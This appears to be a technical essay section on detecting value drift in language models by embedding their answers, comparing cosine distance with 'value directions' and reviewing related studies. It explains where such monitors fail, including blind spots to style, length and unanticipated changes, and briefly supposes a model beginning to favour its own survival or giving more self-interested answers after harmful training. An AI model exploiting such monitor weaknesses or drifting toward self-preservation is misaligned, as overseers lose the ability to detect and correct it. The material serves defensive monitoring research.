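*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to applying sentence embeddings to values. The method prompts a model for the morally relevant features of a case, alters the case, and prompts it again. It then embeds both lists of features with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and treats a high cosine similarity as a sign that the alteration did not change what the model treated as relevant.

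The study gives two reference points for interpreting the similarities. One is the average similarity between answers to unrelated moral cases, which serves as a floor. The other is a much weaker model, which should score visibly lower if the measure can detect real failures. But a weaker model also differs in skill and style, so a low score wouldn't show that the measure responds specifically to moral judgment. The study also doesn't test for drift, because it varies the case rather than the model version.

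The study lists reproducibility as an advantage of embeddings, since the same pair of answers always gets the same similarity. Kaplan's results suggest this advantage is small. When the classifier scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. It accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the monitored models' randomness, which remains however the answers are scored.

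Researchers could make the missing comparison without training any new models. Kaplan has published a score for every reply and offers most of the replies to researchers on request. Researchers could embed the replies that Qwen gave with reasoning off and measure the distance between each harmfully trained copy's replies and the control's. If embedding distance tracks the change in values, it should rise with the harmful share. A perfect ordering of the five shares in the table would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring by luck. It would still be weak evidence, because the wording of the answers may also change steadily as the harmful share grows.

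A comparison within a single pair of models would be more informative. The self-interest test has 180 prompts (30 questions in six wordings each). At 75 percent harmful, the 30-point fall means about 55 more non-aligned answers than the control gave. A researcher could check whether the answers that switched category lie further from the control's answers than those that did not. Both groups come from the same two models, so a general difference in style would affect both and could not alone explain a gap between them. If the switched answers were further away only about half the time, embedding distance would have missed a large change in values that a simple classifier detected.

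The researcher could also use the same replies to measure how much distance harmless training produces. This would mean comparing the distance between the unmodified model and the control copy, which have similar self-interest scores, with the distance between the control and the 75 percent copy. If the first distance is as large as the second, no threshold on the average distance could distinguish the harmful training from training on correct advice.

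## Reading a value direction instead of a distance

An embedding can contain information about a text's values even if its distance from other embeddings barely reflects that information. In the idealised embedding used earlier, every vector records the stance exactly, but a complete reversal of stance produces a distance of only 0.08. If real embeddings are similar, a monitor could get more information from the same vectors by measuring how far answers move along a value direction, which is the line from one stance to the other.

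### How a value direction works

A developer first collects texts from two opposite poles, such as arguments for and against admitting more immigrants. After embedding them, the developer subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

d = (average of the positive examples) − (average of the negative examples)

w = d / ‖d‖

Anything the two groups share, such as their topic, cancels in the subtraction. The score of a text with embedding u is the dot product w · u, which is higher the closer the text lies to the positive pole. Drift is the change in the mean score:

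drift = w · (m_new − m_old)

Here m_old and m_new are the average embeddings of the old and new answers. The result, unlike a distance, has a sign that shows which way the model moved.

In the idealised embedding, the stance coordinate is +0.2 for a supporting answer and −0.2 for an opposing one. If the examples differ only in stance, the score equals this coordinate. The table starts from a baseline of only supporting answers.

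| Change | New mean score | Change in mean score | Distance between centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reversed in all answers | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Stance reversed in 10% of answers | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Style reversed in all answers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |

For a change of stance, the score and the centroid distance measure the same movement, since 0.0008 is half the square of 0.04, but the score leaves out everything else. When the model picked its style at random, it took about 500 questions to detect reversals on 10 percent of them by distance, whereas a score that ignores style would show the first reversed answer.

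Changes in opposite directions still cancel out in the mean score, as they do in a centroid, so a monitor should also list the change for each question.

Poorly matched examples can make a direction more sensitive to style than to stance. Suppose all the supporting examples are formal and all the opposing ones are informal, and that formal and informal are the two opposite styles in the idealised embedding. The direction then combines stance, with a weight of 0.63, and style, with a weight of 0.77. Changing only the style moves the score by 0.38, while completely reversing the stance moves it by only 0.25. The two groups therefore need the same mix of lengths, tones and formats.

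### Negation that similarity does not use

*Similarity Is Not Logic* measures how little negation affects similarity in CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space so that people can search for images with text. When a query named an object, CLIP scored an image containing the object above one without it 88 percent of the time. Adding "no" to the query should have reversed this order, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.94), and images without the object scored higher only about 12 percent of the time.

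Yet negation shifts the text vectors in a fairly consistent direction. The shifts for different objects had an average cosine of 0.62 with one another and the correct sign 70 percent of the time. The researchers also split the embedding of each negated query into a part that matched the plain query and a remainder. Giving the remainder more weight raised the success rate from 12 to about 66 percent.

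This did not work for queries of the form "neither A nor B", where the remainder favoured the correct images only 17 percent of the time, so giving it more weight could not help. Five versions of CLIP retrained on negated captions succeeded on "no" queries only 9 to 19 percent of the time. Measuring the evidence for the object alone and applying the "no" afterwards gave the right order 89 percent of the time.

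A monitor can do the same by scoring each answer's stance and then comparing the scores. The result applies only loosely, because CLIP compares text with images, while a monitor compares text with text.

### A moral direction in Sentence-BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a moral direction in ordinary sentence embeddings. They put 54 verbs, from "murder" to "congratulate", into ten question templates such as "Should I …?" and embedded the questions with Sentence-BERT. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most.

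This method needs no labels, but its results depended heavily on the choice of verbs. The researchers had picked verbs that an earlier method rated clearly good, clearly bad or in between. When they picked verbs at random instead, the resulting direction correlated at most moderately with human judgments.

In a test of the direction, 29 students and 234 online participants answered yes or no to moral questions, such as whether one should kill time and whether one should kill people. The balance of yes and no answers correlated with the direction's scores at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants.

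Another of their tests is closer to what a monitor has to do. It used 966 pairs of statements, many of them almost identical, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person. Cosine distance is weakest on such near-identical pairs. Scoring statements along the direction identified the more acceptable one in 84 percent of all the pairs.

The scores for single phrases were less reliable. On a scale from −1 to 1, "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants gave it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored 0.1, while the participants gave it 0.9. These errors largely cancel when a monitor compares two versions of the model that discuss the same acts, but if the new version mentions meat more often, its score would fall even if its values had not changed.

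The result also depended on the embedding model. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, Schramowski and colleagues found several weaker directions instead of a single clear one. A developer therefore has to build and test a separate direction for each embedding model.

They also describe an older and simpler method, which needs only two reference texts, a and b:

score(u) = cos(a, u) − cos(b, u)

If all the vectors have length 1, this score equals (a − b) · u, where a − b is a value direction built from one example per pole. In the idealised embedding, a supporting answer has a similarity of 1 to a supporting reference and 0.92 to an opposing one, which gives a score of 0.08. An opposing answer scores −0.08. Both similarities are high in each case, but the sign of their difference identifies the stance. A developer could calculate the score with any tool that reports cosine similarity, but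 with only one pair of references, it is very sensitive to their wording.

### A grammar direction that measures morality

The idealised embedding gives stance and style separate coordinates. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether real models represent different kinds of "good" separately in this way. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

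The researchers then built directions in two commercial embedding models. For morality, they subtracted the embeddings of phrases such as "morally wrong" from those of phrases such as "morally virtuous". For grammar, they did the same with phrases such as "ungrammatical" and "grammatical". The table shows how each direction's scores correlated with the human ratings.

| Embedding model | Direction | Correlation with moral ratings | Correlation with grammar ratings |
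|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Moral | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Grammar | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Gemini embedding-001 | Moral | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Gemini embedding-001 | Grammar | 0.59 | −0.09 |

In OpenAI's model, the moral direction worked well. Scores along it tracked the moral ratings and did not change with the grammatical errors, so a monitor that used it would probably not flag sloppy grammar as a change in values. The grammar direction failed because it mostly measured how moral the act was. A direction may therefore not measure what its name suggests, even when the phrases that define it look unambiguous.

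Cho and colleagues describe the Gemini results as highly similar, but the moral direction was clearly worse with Gemini. Its scores correlated with grammar at 0.33, so worse grammar could be mistaken for a moral decline.

One likely cause is that people use words such as "good" for both deeds and sentences. In the OpenAI model, the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.58, while a control direction for physical movement correlated at only 0.04 with either. Other kinds of judgment may overlap too. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dominant direction inside one Qwen model that underlies judgments about both what is good and what is true. If a moral direction partly measures general approval, an update that makes a model more cheerful could raise its moral score, though the grammar study did not test this.

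A common remedy for such overlap is to subtract the unwanted direction from the value direction. This is risky if nobody has checked what the unwanted direction measures. In the OpenAI model, subtracting the "grammar" direction would remove mainly moral information.

The correlation of 0.82 also comes from an easy test. Seven of the 17 acts were clearly good, seven were clearly bad and only three were neutral. Most value-laden questions people ask chatbots concern acts that reasonable people disagree about.

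### Moral subject matter, good acts and approval

The meaning of a direction depends on what its examples contrast. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers on vectors inside open language models to separate moral sentences from neutral ones. The resulting directions detect that a text is about care or loyalty, for example, but not whether it favours them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, also used internal vectors, but contrasted one moral concern with the others. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. Those directions also identify which concern a text raises.

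Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, applied value directions to text that models wrote. He asked models from six companies to rate how wrong various acts were and to explain each rating. For each moral concern, he computed a direction by subtracting the average embedding of "vice" words from that of "virtue" words, then measured how closely the words in each explanation matched it. Models from xAI used less language of care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

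His formula squares each word's score after subtracting a baseline, so +0.2 and −0.2 both count as 0.04. It therefore measures how much moral language an explanation contains, but an explanation full of cruelty and one full of kindness could get the same result. A monitor meant to detect the direction of a change has to leave out the squaring.

Even a signed direction may measure the wrong thing. The test sentences used by Schramowski and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues mostly describe acts without stating an opinion about them. A high correlation on these sentences shows that the score tracks whether the act is good, but a monitor needs to measure whether the model approves of it. Four invented sentences show the difference.

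| Text | Score if the direction tracks the act | Score if it tracks the speaker's values |
|---|---|---|
| "Giving blood is admirable." | High | High |
| "Giving blood is foolish." | High | Low |
| "Shoplifting is wrong." | Low | High |
| "Shoplifting is fine." | Low | Low |

Suppose a model used to write phishing emails on request and now refuses. Its old answer was a polite message about a bank account, while its refusal mentions fraud and stolen passwords. A value direction that tracks the acts mentioned in a text could give the refusal the lower score, which would look like a decline even though the model had become safer.

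Better examples may not solve this for a general "good values" direction. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a part for the act and a part for the speaker's attitude. In the positive examples, the speaker approves of good acts and disapproves of bad ones. In the negative examples, the speaker does the reverse. Both groups then contain the same acts and the same attitudes in equal numbers, so the difference between their average embeddings is zero. A general direction can exist only if the embedding also represents how act and attitude combine.

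Using a separate direction for each topic avoids the problem. If all the examples concern shoplifting, the act is the same throughout and cancels, leaving only the attitude. The developer then decides which end of each direction is better, or reports the change without judging it. This takes more work. A monitor that covers 11 topics needs at least 11 sets of examples, and a topic such as abortion may need several because it includes distinct questions.

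With few examples, the direction can be unstable. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 pairs of sentences for each direction, redrew them at random 200 times and recalculated the direction each time. He counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. A developer can run the same check with very little compute, because the examples need embedding only once.

### Long answers

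These directions come from words, short phrases and single sentences, not from answers of several paragraphs. In the earlier calculation for a ten-sentence answer, reversing one sentence produced a hundredth of the distance that reversing all ten did. The change in stance score shrinks only tenfold, from 0.4 to 0.04. A direction therefore works better than distance on long answers, but a balanced answer that discusses both theft and charity will still score near the middle whatever its verdict.

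Answer length alone can also change the score. In the earlier figures for BGE, the component shared by all texts grows from 45 percent of the embedding's squared length at 10 words to 61 percent at 150 words. If the value direction is at right angles to that component, a score of 0.20 at 10 words falls to about 0.17 at 150 words. That fall is almost as large as the fall from reversing the stance in 10 percent of answers in the idealised example. Longer answers pull scores towards zero, so a change in length is easiest to mistake for drift when the baseline answers lean strongly to one side.

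The rewriting test suggested earlier for distances also works for directions. The score should change much more when a rewrite reverses the verdict than when it makes the same answer shorter or more formal.

### Embeddings trained on values

Another approach is to train an embedding model so that distance itself reflects values. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one called UniVaR in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. They took 87 values from research such as the World Values Survey and had language models write questions that would bring out those values. After checking and rephrasing, they had about 21,000 questions. They put these to 15 language models in 25 languages and translated the answers into English, which gave about a million question-answer pairs.

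The training assumes that each model has one set of values in each language. Given two sets of answers from the same model in the same language, the network is trained to produce embeddings that share as much information as possible. Rephrasing and translation are meant to remove shared wording, so that the answers mainly have values in common.

To validate UniVaR, the researchers tested whether they could identify which model and language an answer came from using its embedding. They used a nearest-neighbour method, which depends on distance because it assigns an answer to the source of the closest known answers. They also used a linear classifier, which can give different weights to different coordinates.

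| Embedding model | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MPNet | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| LaBSE | 4.0% | 11.8% |
| UniVaR (five question-answer pairs at a time) | 20.4% | 18.7% |

The ordinary embedding models contained much more information about the source than their distances reflected. With Nomic Embed, for example, the classifier was right about seven times as often as the nearest-neighbour method. UniVaR did about equally well with both methods, so its training had made the distances reflect that information.

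UniVaR could identify the source of an answer without detecting the source's values. Two models with the same values may differ in how they organise an answer, how many caveats they add or how much they write, and translation into English preserves much of this. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that their training can retain irrelevant information shared by both sets of answers. They also report that UniVaR is less affected by writing style and traces of translation. We cannot tell from the identification scores alone how much of UniVaR's success comes from values.

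UniVaR was trained to separate sources, so after an update it might separate the old and new versions by their stylistic habits instead of their values. A more direct test of whether it measures values would compare its distances with human ratings of the values in each answer, or with the distances it gives after a purely stylistic change.

Zhang and colleagues instead built a map of values from the answers of World Values Survey respondents, using ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and placed language models on the same map. Because the human data fix the map, adding a new model does not change it, and every position relates to named values. The map covers only what those ten values can express, the limitation that UniVaR's designers wanted to overcome.

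### Changes that nobody looked for

A developer has to choose a value direction before the update, and measuring along that direction misses any change at right angles to it. A monitor with directions for immigration and abortion might not detect a change if a model began to favour its own survival. Cosine distance would register such a change, even if only weakly.

The two measures can work together. If the chosen directions are at right angles to one another, the squared movement of the average embedding splits exactly:

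‖m_new − m_old‖² = (sum of the squared changes in the scores) + remainder

Suppose every answer in the idealised embedding changes style and 10 percent also reverse their stance. The squared movement is about 0.24, and stance accounts for 0.0016 of it, less than 1 percent. The score reveals the change of stance, which the distance would hide, and the large remainder shows that something else changed too.

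To find out what changed, the developer can treat the movement, m_new − m_old, as a direction. They compute it from half of the questions, then score the old and new answers to the other half along it. Using separate halves matters because chance alone always produces some movement, and answers used to compute a direction tend to score as if the change were real. If the new answers to the other half also score higher than the old ones, the change is probably general. Someone can then read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to see whether they differ in tone, in facts or in what the model favours.
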